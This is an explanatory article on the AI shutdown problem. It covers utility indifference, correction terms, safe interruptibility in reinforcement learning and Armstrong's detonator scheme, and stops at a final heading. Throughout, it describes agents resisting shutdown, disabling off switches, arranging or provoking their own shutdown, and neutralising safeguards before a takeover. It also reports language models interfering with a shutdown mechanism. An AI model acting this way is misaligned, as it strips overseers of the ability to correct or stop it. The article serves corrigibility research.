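# Objectives that make an agent accept shutdown by weighting counterfactual outcomes

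## The shutdown problem and why a fixed payoff does not solve it

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that shuts down when its operators press a button, and that doesn't try to prevent or cause the press. It is part of a larger subject called corrigibility. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the breakage, and preserves their ability to correct it as it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, which makes it the easiest to study mathematically.

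One family of proposals changes the agent's objective without changing its abilities or the shutdown button. These proposals adjust how much weight the agent gives to the outcomes with the button pressed and unpressed, and how the two relate. Such adjustments become necessary as soon as an agent with an ordinary objective can reach its own shutdown button.

### Why an ordinary goal favours staying on

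Most of the work on this problem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and a world model, which assigns a probability to each outcome given each action. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent takes the action for which this sum is largest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality". The theory puts no limit on what the agent's goal may be. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, notes that it is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

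Thornley (2024) stresses in *The shutdown problem* that the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, and these may be wrong. They also determine whether there is a problem, since it arises only for agents that know humans can turn them off and can influence whether that happens. DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero almost certainly does not know that humans could turn it off, and it could not stop them if it did.

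Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives the example of a chess robot whose utility depends only on winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it can play no more chess, so that future has very low utility. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore adopts the subgoal of preventing the unplugging, even though its utility function doesn't include survival. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying, the subgoal becomes stopping the roboticist permanently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same argument with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Conitzer (2026) quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. Russell applies it to "more or less" any definite objective, and Soares and colleagues to "almost any utility function". This is still the standard view. *ShutdownMod* (2026),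 a paper on testing how AI models respond to shutdown requests, repeats it and cites a series of works starting with Omohundro (2008).

Tarsney defines "almost any" by supposing that the agent's utility function is drawn at random, by a method that favours no outcome in advance and excludes no region of possible functions. A subgoal is then convergent if an agent with such a random goal is more likely than not to pursue it. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent in this sense, and staying switched on is a way of keeping at least some power. But in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks the agent's options, so the result yields no prediction. It is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

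Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different objection, that an agent may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against resisting shutdown. Self-preservation may serve one goal but not the agent's goals as a whole, so the argument needs premises about which goals the agent has and how much weight each carries. This seems right as a criticism of forecasts about AI systems in general. It matters less to someone designing a shutdown button, because the button is meant for cases where the agent's goals came out wrong, and the designer can hardly rely on faulty goals to include the right amount of respect for the button.

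Soares and colleagues reject the obvious patch of penalising the agent for blocking the button or deceiving its programmers. An agent that still gains from misleading people will search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception, and they regard this search as dangerous even if it is likely to fail. They compare the patch to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They want an objective that gives the agent nothing to gain from interfering.

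### The three-step model

To look for such an objective they use a model with three steps:

1. The agent takes a first action, $a_1$.
2. The programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation, $o$, that tells it which.
3. The agent takes a second action, $a_2$. Some of the available second actions amount to shutting down.

The world model supplies $p(o\,;a_1)$, the probability of each observation after each first action. The utility function $U(a_1, o, a_2)$ scores the whole sequence. The agent plans backwards: for each first action and observation it works out the best second action, $A_2(a_1,o)$, and it then chooses the first action that maximises

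$$E[U\,;a_1] = \sum_o p(o\,;a_1)\; U\big(a_1,\,o,\,A_2(a_1,o)\big).$$

The problem arises at the first step, when the agent acts before it knows whether anyone will press the button. Its action can change the chance that someone does. For example, it might cut a wire or talk the programmers out of their worries.

Two utility functions go into $U$. The normal utility function, $U_N$, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want done. It may be flawed, and they do not trust it. The shutdown utility function, $U_S$, is a goal that the agent meets best by shutting down safely. The task is to combine the two into a single $U$ that satisfies five desiderata:

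1. $U$ gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. $U$ gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. $U$ gives it no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise bring a press about.
4. $U$ gives it an incentive to build successor agents (subsystems, or new versions of itself) only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises $U_N$.

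The fifth item, usefulness, is needed because a machine that never does anything satisfies the other four. Thornley observes that if only useless agents accept shutdown, developers may choose to build useful agents that don't. The third item is more open to dispute. Thorstad drops it from his version of the problem because people may want an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

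Soares and colleagues study the shutdown button as a toy model of correction in general, simple enough to prove results about, and do not expect anyone to install a literal one on a real agent. They also call their assumption that the programmers already have a specification of $U_S$ unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world could shut down by saving its state to disk and cutting the power. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, however, stopping all the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking down everything it has started would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days. The results below set aside the difficulty of defining shutdown and assume that $U_S$ identifies it correctly.

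### A constant reward for shutdown

The simplest combination uses $U_N$ when the button stays unpressed and $U_S$ after a press, where $U_S$ equals a constant $c$ if the agent shuts down and something lower if it does not. This satisfies the first desideratum, because shutting down is the agent's best option after a press. The size of $c$ matters a great deal once the same agent weighs it against amounts of $U_N$, though it would not matter under $U_S$ alone, because adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by a positive number changes none of the agent's choices.

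Suppose that continuing to operate is worth 100 and that there is a 0.5 chance that someone presses the shutdown button. The agent can disable the button, which prevents any press, or make certain that someone presses it. Either action subtracts 1 from $U_N$, so it reduces the agent's score only if the button stays unpressed.

| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Force a press |
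|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 99 | 0 |
| 98 | 99 | 99 | 98 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 200 | 150 | 99 | 200 |

If shutdown is worth 0, leaving the button alone gives $0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50$ and disabling it gives 99, so the agent disables it. If shutdown is worth 200, leaving the button alone gives 150 and ensuring that it is pressed gives 200, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

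Soares and colleagues prove both halves in general. Take a default action, and write $P$ for the probability that the button stays unpressed after it. Take also a manipulative action that costs $\chi$ in terms of $U_N$ and raises that probability by $\delta$. Let $v$ be what the manipulative action yields if no press comes. Compared with the default, manipulation changes the agent's expected utility by

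$$\delta\,(v - c) - P\chi.$$

The first term is the gain from moving probability from the shutdown payoff to continued operation, and the second is the loss from the manipulation. The total is positive, and the agent prefers the manipulation, whenever the shutdown payoff $c$ is below the threshold $v - P\chi/\delta$. This is Theorem 1, and it holds for any such manipulative action. In the example the threshold is $99 - 0.5 \times 1/0.5 = 98$, where the table shows a tie between disabling the button and leaving it.

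Theorem 2 describes the opposite failure. If an action is otherwise worse for the agent but makes a press more likely, the agent prefers that action once the payoff exceeds another threshold, which is 100 in the example. Soares and colleagues consider this failure potentially very dangerous, even though the agent ends up switched off. People press the button when the agent misbehaves, so an agent that strongly prefers a press and cannot reach the button has a reason to do harm deliberately until somebody presses it.

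The agent leaves the button alone if the shutdown payoff is between the two thresholds, here 98 and 100. The width of this range depends on how much utility the agent loses by manipulating the button. If disabling the button or forcing a press reduced its utility by 10, any payoff between 80 and 100 would work. If the loss were 0.01, the payoff would have to be between 99.98 and 100. More capable agents will presumably lose less by manipulating the button, so the designer's margin for error shrinks as the agent improves.

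In this simple setting, Soares and colleagues balance the two outcomes by setting $c$ equal to the most $U_N$ the agent could obtain with the button unpressed, which is 100 in the example. This works only if the designer knows that maximum when building the agent and it doesn't change afterwards, and neither is likely. They illustrate the problem with an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If the win raises the value of continuing from 100 to 150 while shutdown is still worth 100, leaving the button alone is worth 125 and disabling it is worth 149. If the agent's prospects instead fall to 60, leaving the button alone is worth 80 and forcing a press is worth 100. Ordinary good or bad luck can therefore give an agent a reason to disable its button or cause it to be pressed, even if the constant was perfectly chosen at the start.

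Thornley proves related results for a wider class of agents than expected utility maximisers. His example is an agent that makes between zero and five discoveries in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it must generally prefer more discoveries to fewer among runs of the same length. Suppose it always does, that its preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available, and that it can compare any two prospects. Then each short run can be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent has a definite preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. Under some further conditions, it acts on those preferences by trying to prevent or cause the button press. A fixed payoff for shutdown is a special case, since a single payoff can equal the value of only one level of success. Thornley also shows that even a minimally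 patient agent will in some cases give up part of its goal early to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will give up more.

Conitzer explores deliberately accepting the second failure. The AI's primary goal would be to shut itself down, and it would help people only if it could not do so. To remove the need for provocation, the designers put a shutdown button just outside a deliberately weak enclosure, which sits inside a much stronger one. Any ability that would worry them should be enough to open the weak enclosure. If they worry about unrestricted web access, for example, visiting a particular page could open it. An AI that became dangerous would then turn itself off before doing anything else. Conitzer warns that the AI might destroy far more than itself, create other powerful systems to make sure it had really shut down, or delay while it arranged conditions in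 its favour. The scheme also depends on people foreseeing every dangerous ability and building an exit for each. It may be worth having as a failsafe, but it gives up the third desideratum.

### Observing an event and bringing it about

If no constant payoff for shutdown works, the payoff has to depend on how well the agent would do without a press. "Without a press" can mean two things.

The standard illustration is a barometer, an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997). A drop in atmospheric pressure lowers the barometer's reading and also brings a storm. The reading and the storm go together because they share this cause, but the reading does not cause the storm. Suppose the pressure is low on 20 days in 100, the barometer tracks it perfectly, and storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the others. Someone who sees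 a low reading should expect a storm with probability 0.8. Calculating this probability is called conditioning, which means considering only the days with a low reading and finding how often a storm follows. It is written $P(\text{storm} \mid \text{low})$ and equals the probability of a storm together with a low reading, divided by the probability of a low reading.

Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle down by hand. This doesn't affect the weather, so the chance of a storm is the same as on any day, $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a storm under this intervention as $P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{low}))$. The hand replaces the needle's usual cause, so the reading no longer carries information about the pressure. The person must not look at the pressure when deciding where to push the needle, or the correlation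 returns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* suggests consulting a randomising device, and describes the required kind of change as "surgical".

A shutdown button resembles the needle, because the programmers' reasons for pressing it are usually connected with how things are going. Suppose a project is equally likely to go well (worth 100) or badly (worth 0), and the programmers press the button exactly when it goes badly. Conditional on no press, the project is worth 100, because the unpressed cases are all good ones. Under $do(\text{no press})$ it is worth 50, because the bad cases are still included, with the button left unpressed. Two agents with the same $U_N$ and the same world model can favor different actions if one uses the first figure and the other uses the second. Soares and colleagues used the conditional figure in their own attempt at a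 payoff that varies.

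## Compensating the agent for being shut down

A payoff that varies with the agent's prospects can exactly match what the agent would lose by being shut down. Armstrong (2010) introduced this idea in *Utility indifference* with the example of a person who sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to do so. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, adapted the proposal to the shutdown button. They use "utility indifference" to mean that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button.

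### The correction term

They define the agent's utility by cases:

$$U(a_1,o,a_2)=\begin{cases}U_N(a_1,o,a_2) & \text{if there is no press}\\[2pt] U_S(a_1,o,a_2)+f(a_1) & \text{if there is a press}\end{cases}$$

The new ingredient is the correction term $f(a_1)$, an amount that the agent receives only after a press:

$$f(a_1)=E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,;a_1]\;-\;E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,;a_1].$$

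The first half is a bonus equal to the normal utility that the agent expects, after taking $a_1$, given that nobody presses the button. Adding this amount after a press removes the agent's reason to prevent one. The second half is a penalty equal to the utility that the agent expects under the shutdown utility function after a press, which removes its reason to cause one.

Suppose the agent expects 100 from normal operation and $U_S$ gives 30 for a safe shutdown. The correction term is then $100-30=70$, so the agent gets $30+70=100$ if the button is pressed. If $U_S$ gave 500 instead, the term would be $-400$ and the total would still be 100. The designers therefore don't have to guess the right size for the shutdown payoff. In a longer run, with many actions and observations, the agent needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. The term then adjusts for good and bad luck. For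 example, if a lottery win raises the agent's prospects from 100 to 150, the bonus also rises by 50.

The agent can predict its second action without knowing $f$, even though that action depends on $U$, and $U$ contains $f$. Since $f(a_1)$ depends only on the first action, it's fixed by the time the agent chooses its second. It adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which is best. After a press the agent therefore picks whatever maximises $U_S$, and without a press it picks whatever maximises $U_N$. It can then calculate $f$ from these predictions, so the definition isn't circular.

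By the same reasoning, after the button is pressed the agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is $U_S$, so it shuts down (Theorem 3 of the paper).

### What the agent ends up maximising

To see how the agent chooses its first action, write $V(a_1)$ for the bonus, $E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,;a_1]$. Without a press, $U$ is simply $U_N$, so the agent expects $V(a_1)$. With a press, it expects

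$$E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,;a_1]+V(a_1)-E[U_S \mid \text{press}\,;a_1]=V(a_1).$$

The two $U_S$ terms cancel. If $P$ is the probability that the button stays unpressed after $a_1$, the overall expectation is

$$E[U\,;a_1]=P\,V(a_1)+(1-P)\,V(a_1)=V(a_1)=E[U_N \mid \text{no press}\,;a_1].$$

$P$ has dropped out. The agent takes whichever first action has the highest normal utility in the unpressed cases, which is Theorem 4.

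In the earlier example, continuing to operate was worth 100, and interfering with the button in either direction cost 1. Leaving the button alone is now worth 100, while disabling it and forcing a press are each worth 99, whatever the chance of a press. If interference cost only 0.01, the agent would still leave the button alone, by 100 to 99.99. A constant payoff left a margin for error that shrank as manipulation became cheaper, and the correction term does away with that problem. (Forcing has to leave some tiny chance of failure here. If a press were completely certain, there would be no unpressed cases to average over and the bonus would have no value.)

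By Theorem 5, until the agent learns whether there has been a press, it acts exactly like a $U_N$-maximiser that is certain there won't be one. The agent may correctly put the chance of a press at 90%, and say so if asked, but this estimate doesn't affect its choices because the objective has removed every way a press could matter to it. The cancellation relies on the agent's own estimates of $U_N$ and $U_S$, so errors in its world model can carry over into the correction term.

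An agent that acts as if no press will come will put no resources into making the machines it builds obey a shutdown command, because doing so would benefit it only after a press (Theorem 6). Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, a formal study of how people can keep the power to shut a system down, add that the agent has no incentive to maintain equipment it needs only during a shutdown, or to check that the instruction it receives is correct. They also say that indifference methods remove the incentive to control the instruction. This is only partly true of the 2015 formula, because although the agent gains nothing by making a press uniformly more or less likely across all outcomes, it can gain a lot by choosing which outcomes a press coincides with.

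### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues demonstrate this with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 under $U_N$ if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and its single observation shows both how the coin landed and whether the button was pressed. The agent can either just watch the toss or first build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, the coin lands heads in half of the cases where the button stays unpressed, so watching is worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times0=5$. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so building the arm is worth 10.

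| First action | Utility after heads | Utility after tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, from the bonus | 10 |

The arm has no effect on the coin. Half the time the coin lands tails and the agent shuts down, having achieved nothing of value under $U_N$. But the bonus gives the agent what it expects to get when the button isn't pressed, and with the arm, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent would give up any amount of utility below 5 to build the arm. This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which rules out giving up utility merely to change the chance of a press. The arm raises $V(a_1)$ itself by moving the bad outcomes into the pressed case.

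The chance of the good outcome doesn't affect the value of building the arm, which would still be worth 10 if heads came up once in a million tosses. An agent like this may take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes.

The agent can also have an incentive to prevent shutdown. Suppose an arm already presses the button when the coin lands heads. The unpressed cases are then all tails, worth 0, and removing the arm raises the figure to 5. Soares and colleagues compare this to programmers who tend to press the button when the agent receives what $U_N$ counts as very good news. Since nobody trusts $U_N$, this may be exactly when they should press it, but the agent has a reason to change that tendency.

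An agent that can't reach its shutdown button can still get people to press it by committing itself to do something destructive after any disappointment. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes the same failure in an AI that terrifies its user whenever the AI has a setback. The AI in effect treats a press as impossible, so if it makes setbacks lead to presses, setbacks seem impossible to it too.

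Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows an agent to encourage its own shutdown, but the arm that presses on tails may still do real damage if the agent provokes people into pressing the button. Stopping when things go badly is not necessarily prudent either, because "badly" here means badly according to $U_N$. Removing the arm that presses on heads also breaks a rule that Thorstad keeps, that the agent must not try to prevent shutdown requests.

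### The lottery and the improbability drive

Fallenstein, who co-wrote the paper, gave a more dramatic version. The agent buys a lottery ticket and builds a device that presses the shutdown button unless the ticket wins. The button stays unpressed only if the agent has won, so the agent values the plan as if winning were certain. This is nicknamed an "infinite improbability drive", after the spaceship engine in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The agent acts as though it could make any event happen, however unlikely, as long as it arranges for the button to be pressed if the event doesn't happen.

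A commenter in an online discussion of Armstrong's idea had raised much the same objection in 2010. In the example, a person who is indifferent to dying can play a ticket that loses 1 with probability 99% and gains 99 with probability 1%. The ticket has an expected value of $-0.99+0.99=0$, the same as not playing. But if the person commits to dying after a loss, they survive only if they win. Because indifference gives death the same value as survival, the plan is worth 99.

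The reply was that someone who dies after losing gets the utility of having lost and survived, so the death gains them nothing. The commenter agreed that this holds once the person knows the result, and changed the example so that the person commits before the draw. The person now instructs someone else to play, and to attempt the killing if the ticket loses in an 11 p.m. draw. They then shut their eyes and ears until midnight, when they learn whether anyone made an attempt. Because they observe nothing in between, they compare "attempt" with "no attempt" as seen from before the draw, and in most cases without an attempt the ticket has won. Armstrong answered that his version compares the two results of a rare random event inside the detonator, and that the lottery has already been lost in both. The commenter accepted this, but the 2015 formula has no such event, so the objection fully applies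 to it.

The agent's incentive also depends on timing. In the coin example, the agent learns about the coin and the button in the same observation, so its bonus can't take account of tails. If it instead saw the coin first and then calculated a fresh bonus, it would expect 0 from carrying on after tails, so the bonus for a press would also be 0 and pressing would gain it nothing. It would profit only by arranging the press before looking at the coin. Such an agent has a reason to act early and to avoid learning things. An overseer would find this hard to spot, because the agent appears to have nothing at stake when the button is pressed.

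### The likeness to evidential decision theory

Soares and colleagues compare the behaviour to evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the world is likely to be given that the agent takes it, even if the action is only a sign of a good outcome and not a cause of it. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", a phrase Soares and colleagues borrow. An agent that builds the arm is like a forecaster who takes down the barometer whenever a storm is coming, then judges the climate by the remaining readings.

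Evidential decision theory conditions on the agent's own action, whereas the 2015 agent conditions on the state of the button. It can do so even with a sound causal model of its actions. It knows that the arm moves the button but doesn't affect the coin. A better theory of how its actions affect the world therefore wouldn't help, because the conditioning is part of the correction term.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but leave the details to later work. The coin example shows why it could. Under $do(\text{no press})$ the button stays unpressed whichever way the coin lands, so the agent still counts tails as possible, and the arm is worth 5 minus the cost of building it. The commenter jessicata made the same distinction in a discussion of *corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning*, a forum post on a later proposal, saying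 that the evidential version of utility indifference has the improbability drive but the causal version doesn't.

### Compensation in agents that learn

So far the agent has planned with a complete world model. Many artificial agents instead use reinforcement learning, trying actions and gradually learning which ones lead to more numerical reward. Interruptions can distort what such an agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. Half the time it rains, and an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside. With these interruptions, a trip outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

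In Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, the operator interrupts the robot by temporarily replacing its policy (its rule for choosing actions) with another one, such as stopping all movement. The robot's observations and rewards are left alone, so the learning algorithm processes the interruption as if the robot had chosen to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions of this kind don't prevent it from eventually learning to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. This is the attitude that Theorem 5 describes, applied to a learning agent. Early in training, only some of the operator's interruptions take effect, since a robot that always stopped at the door could never learn what lies beyond it. The share that takes effect then rises towards 100%.

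Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already has this property. It keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, one for each action $a$ in each state $s$. After the agent takes an action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm updates the table:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum values $s'$ by the best action available there, whatever the agent goes on to do. If an operator stops the robot in $s'$, the robot may learn that stopping earns little, but it doesn't lower its estimate of $s'$ or of the action that led there. Algorithms that can learn about one policy while following another are called off-policy. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, calculates that the compensation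 Q-learning needs for an interruption is exactly zero.

Q-learning doesn't manage the news either, as long as its state includes the relevant facts. After an interruption, it uses the value of the best it could have done from the state it actually reached. If the coin landed tails, that is the value of tails, and the cases where it landed heads add nothing.

Unlike Q-learning, the closely related algorithm Sarsa needs a correction. It updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent actually takes next, rather than the highest value available, so forced actions affect those estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove with a two-state example that this can permanently change Sarsa's behaviour. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it can earn 1 again, but an interruption would force it to take an action that earns 0. Each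 reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen on at least half of the visits to the second state, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa learns these lower values and stays in the first state, so it never gets interrupted.

The correction that Armstrong gives for Sarsa is

$$\alpha\gamma\,\big[\,Q(s',a_{\text{own}})-Q(s',a_{\text{forced}})\,\big],$$

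where $a_{\text{own}}$ is the action that the agent would have chosen and $a_{\text{forced}}$ is the one that the interruption imposed. As in the 2015 formula, there is a bonus for what the agent would otherwise have expected and a penalty for what it expects now. Take $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose that the agent's own choice is worth 10 and the forced one 2. The ordinary update would include $0.1\times0.9\times2=0.18$ for the next step. The correction adds $0.1\times0.9\times8=0.72$, which makes 0.90, just as if the agent had followed its own choice. Orseau and Armstrong's modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, gets the same effect by drawing the next action for the update from the agent's own policy. They prove that both Safe Sarsa and Q-learning are safely interruptible in finite environments where every state is reachable, as long as the agent keeps exploring enough.

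Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that whether an agent disables its off switch depends on which actions its algorithm takes into account, not on whether the algorithm is off-policy. They study four algorithms: Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, a "virtual" Sarsa that works like Safe Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the policy with the highest total reward. In a small grid world, a supervisor might stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. After 100 million training steps, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled it. Virtual Sarsa is not off-policy, but like Q-learning it values the future by the actions it would choose, whereas the other two take account of the actions that really happen.

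A second grid world showed a drawback of this. It contained a bottle of whisky that gave a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. The two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and the two that had disabled the switch avoided it. Q-learning ignores any change to its actions, whether it comes from a supervisor or the whisky. Langlois and Everitt point out that it would learn to avoid the whisky if the designers recorded the random moves as part of the environment. It must also learn to avoid interruptions if they are recorded that way, so the safety of Q-learning depends on how the designers record them.

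### Agents that can model their own button

Q-learning doesn't interfere with its off switch because its calculations don't represent the possibility that someone will override its next action. Greater intelligence doesn't necessarily remove this limitation. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that no real computer could run, which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent would have to resist shutdown. It does show that intelligence alone isn't enough to produce resistance, but this agent also plans as if its future actions will be the ones it chooses.

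A wiki article, also titled *utility indifference*, argues that an artificial general intelligence would probably lack this blindness. The 2016 results don't cover agents that understand how a shutdown would affect their goals, or agents that can rewrite their own code. An agent that understood shutdown could read about its button in its documentation and plan around it before anyone had pressed it, so changing how it learns from past interruptions wouldn't prevent this.

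Current AI agents can already do some of this. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested language models with software tools in environments that contained an explicit shutdown mechanism. According to the summary in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), some of the models interfered with the mechanism while trying to finish a task. This doesn't establish that they have a goal of self-preservation, but unlike Q-learning, they clearly take the button into account. Compensation for agents like these has to work through what they expect when they plan, as the 2015 correction term does. But an agent that can predict presses well enough to need that term can also predict them well enough to manage the news.

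The 2016 paper leaves two cases open. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether every learning algorithm is easy to make safely interruptible, and they name policy search as a doubtful case. The evolution strategy that disabled its off switch is a form of policy search. The other case is an interruption the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour's shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The operators would want the agent to accept the interruption and prepare for it, for example by leaving its work in a safe state. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to prepare, and Orseau and Armstrong think this may need a completely different solution.

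## Tying the objective to events the agent cannot influence

An agent can exploit the 2015 correction term because the term conditions on the button press, which the agent can influence. Armstrong's 2010 proposal conditions instead on the random event inside the detonator, which happens after the person has pressed the button.

### A detonator that sometimes fails

Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives a numerical version of the detonator example. An observer will press the detonator in an hour if the AI tries to seize power. Pressing it triggers a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. The AI can cooperate, try to take over while ignoring the observer, or try to take over and also get control of the observer. Controlling the observer adds risk, so the takeover fails for reasons other than the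 explosives 2% of the time if the AI does this and 1% of the time if it doesn't.

Suppose that being in control is worth 1 to the AI, that an explosion or a failed takeover is worth 0, and that $p=0.99$. Ignoring the observer is then worth $0.99\times0.01$, or about 0.01, and controlling the observer is worth 0.98. If the utility function instead counts an explosion the same as a successful takeover, ignoring the observer is worth 0.99, more than the 0.98 from controlling it. The AI therefore leaves the observer alone, and the explosives destroy the AI 98% of the time. The change removes the AI's reason to disable the safeguard before attempting a takeover, but it doesn't discourage the attempt itself.

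In this toy example, the designers could make the explosives perfectly reliable and give an explosion the same value as a takeover. In general, no fixed value works. But if the explosives sometimes fail, the utility function already assigns values to the failures, and the designers can transfer those values to the explosions.

Armstrong first thought of adding the same amount to every outcome with a detonation, so that their average value equals the average without one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the averages can stop matching when the AI learns more. Suppose there are four equally likely outcomes, two without a detonation, worth 2 and 0, and two with a detonation, both worth 0. The averages are 1 and 0, so the correction adds 1 to each detonation outcome. If the AI then learns something that rules out the second outcome of each pair, the remaining outcome without a detonation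 is worth 2 and the one with a detonation is worth 1, so the AI again has a reason to prevent a detonation.

Armstrong's answer was to group together the outcomes that share the same history up to the measurement. Write $E_1$ for the outcomes in a group where the explosives go off and $E_0$ for those where they fail. Each outcome $\omega$ in $E_1$ gets the corrected utility

$$v(\omega)=u(\omega)-U(E_1)+U(E_0),$$

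where $u$ is the original utility and $U(E)$ is its average over $E$. In the example, if the first outcomes of each pair share one history and the second outcomes share another, the two detonation outcomes are now worth 2 and 0. Nothing the AI learns before the measurement can break the tie. Armstrong's paper *Utility indifference* proves that the agent's decisions before the measurement are the same whatever $p$ is.

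The paper recommends a quantum measurement so that $p$ stays fixed. Both results must also remain possible. If the AI could work out in advance that the explosives were certain to go off, the correction would require averaging over outcomes with probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero.

A commenter on the post pointed out that this AI would still have to account for everything else the observer could do, such as calling the people who run the power plant, so it would probably appear cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong agreed that the explosives might make little difference, but thought the AI might spend time neutralising the other countermeasures first, which would give people some warning.

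### A bet on the blocked signal

Fallenstein worked out which probabilities such an agent is effectively using. In the shutdown version, pressing the button sends a signal, and a random event blocks the signal with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$. The agent switches to $U_S$ only if somebody presses and the signal arrives. Its correction term then gives it the $U_N$ it would have expected if somebody had pressed and the signal had been blocked. The $U_S$ terms cancel as they did in the 2015 formula, which leaves

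$$P(\text{no press})\,E[U_N\mid\text{no press}]+P(\text{press})\,E[U_N\mid\text{press, blocked}].$$

If the chance of a press is one half, the agent plans with these figures:

| Case | Real probability | Weight in the agent's planning |
|---|---|---|
| No press | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press, signal blocked | $0.5\,\varepsilon$ | 0.5 |
| Press, signal arrives | $0.5\,(1-\varepsilon)$ | 0 |

The objective deletes the case where the signal arrives and stretches the case where it doesn't to fill the gap.

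This defeats the mechanical arm that presses the button when a coin lands tails. Tails now still counts in the calculation, as a press with a blocked signal, worth 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching the toss. Fallenstein could find no way to build an improbability drive against this version, but did not prove that none exists. The result depends on the agent having no influence over the random event. If the agent could influence it, it could ensure that the button was pressed and then arrange for the signal to fail only if its lottery ticket won.

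However, the agent's planning weights are badly wrong about the signal, and other people can profit from that. Suppose the chance of a blocked signal is $10^{-100}$. The agent promises a businessperson that it will have its button pressed, and proposes a bet. The businessperson gets everything the agent owns if the signal arrives, and pays the agent ten times as much if the signal is blocked. The agent plans as though a press always comes with a blocked signal, so it counts the bet as a sure gain of ten times its assets. The businessperson sees a nearly certain profit and accepts, and the agent loses all its assets.

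The agent can make this bet even when it knows the true odds, because its objective gives no weight to the case in which it loses. To win, it must also get its own shutdown button pressed, so an agent designed to be indifferent to shutdown now has a reason to cause it.

### Events that no policy can bias

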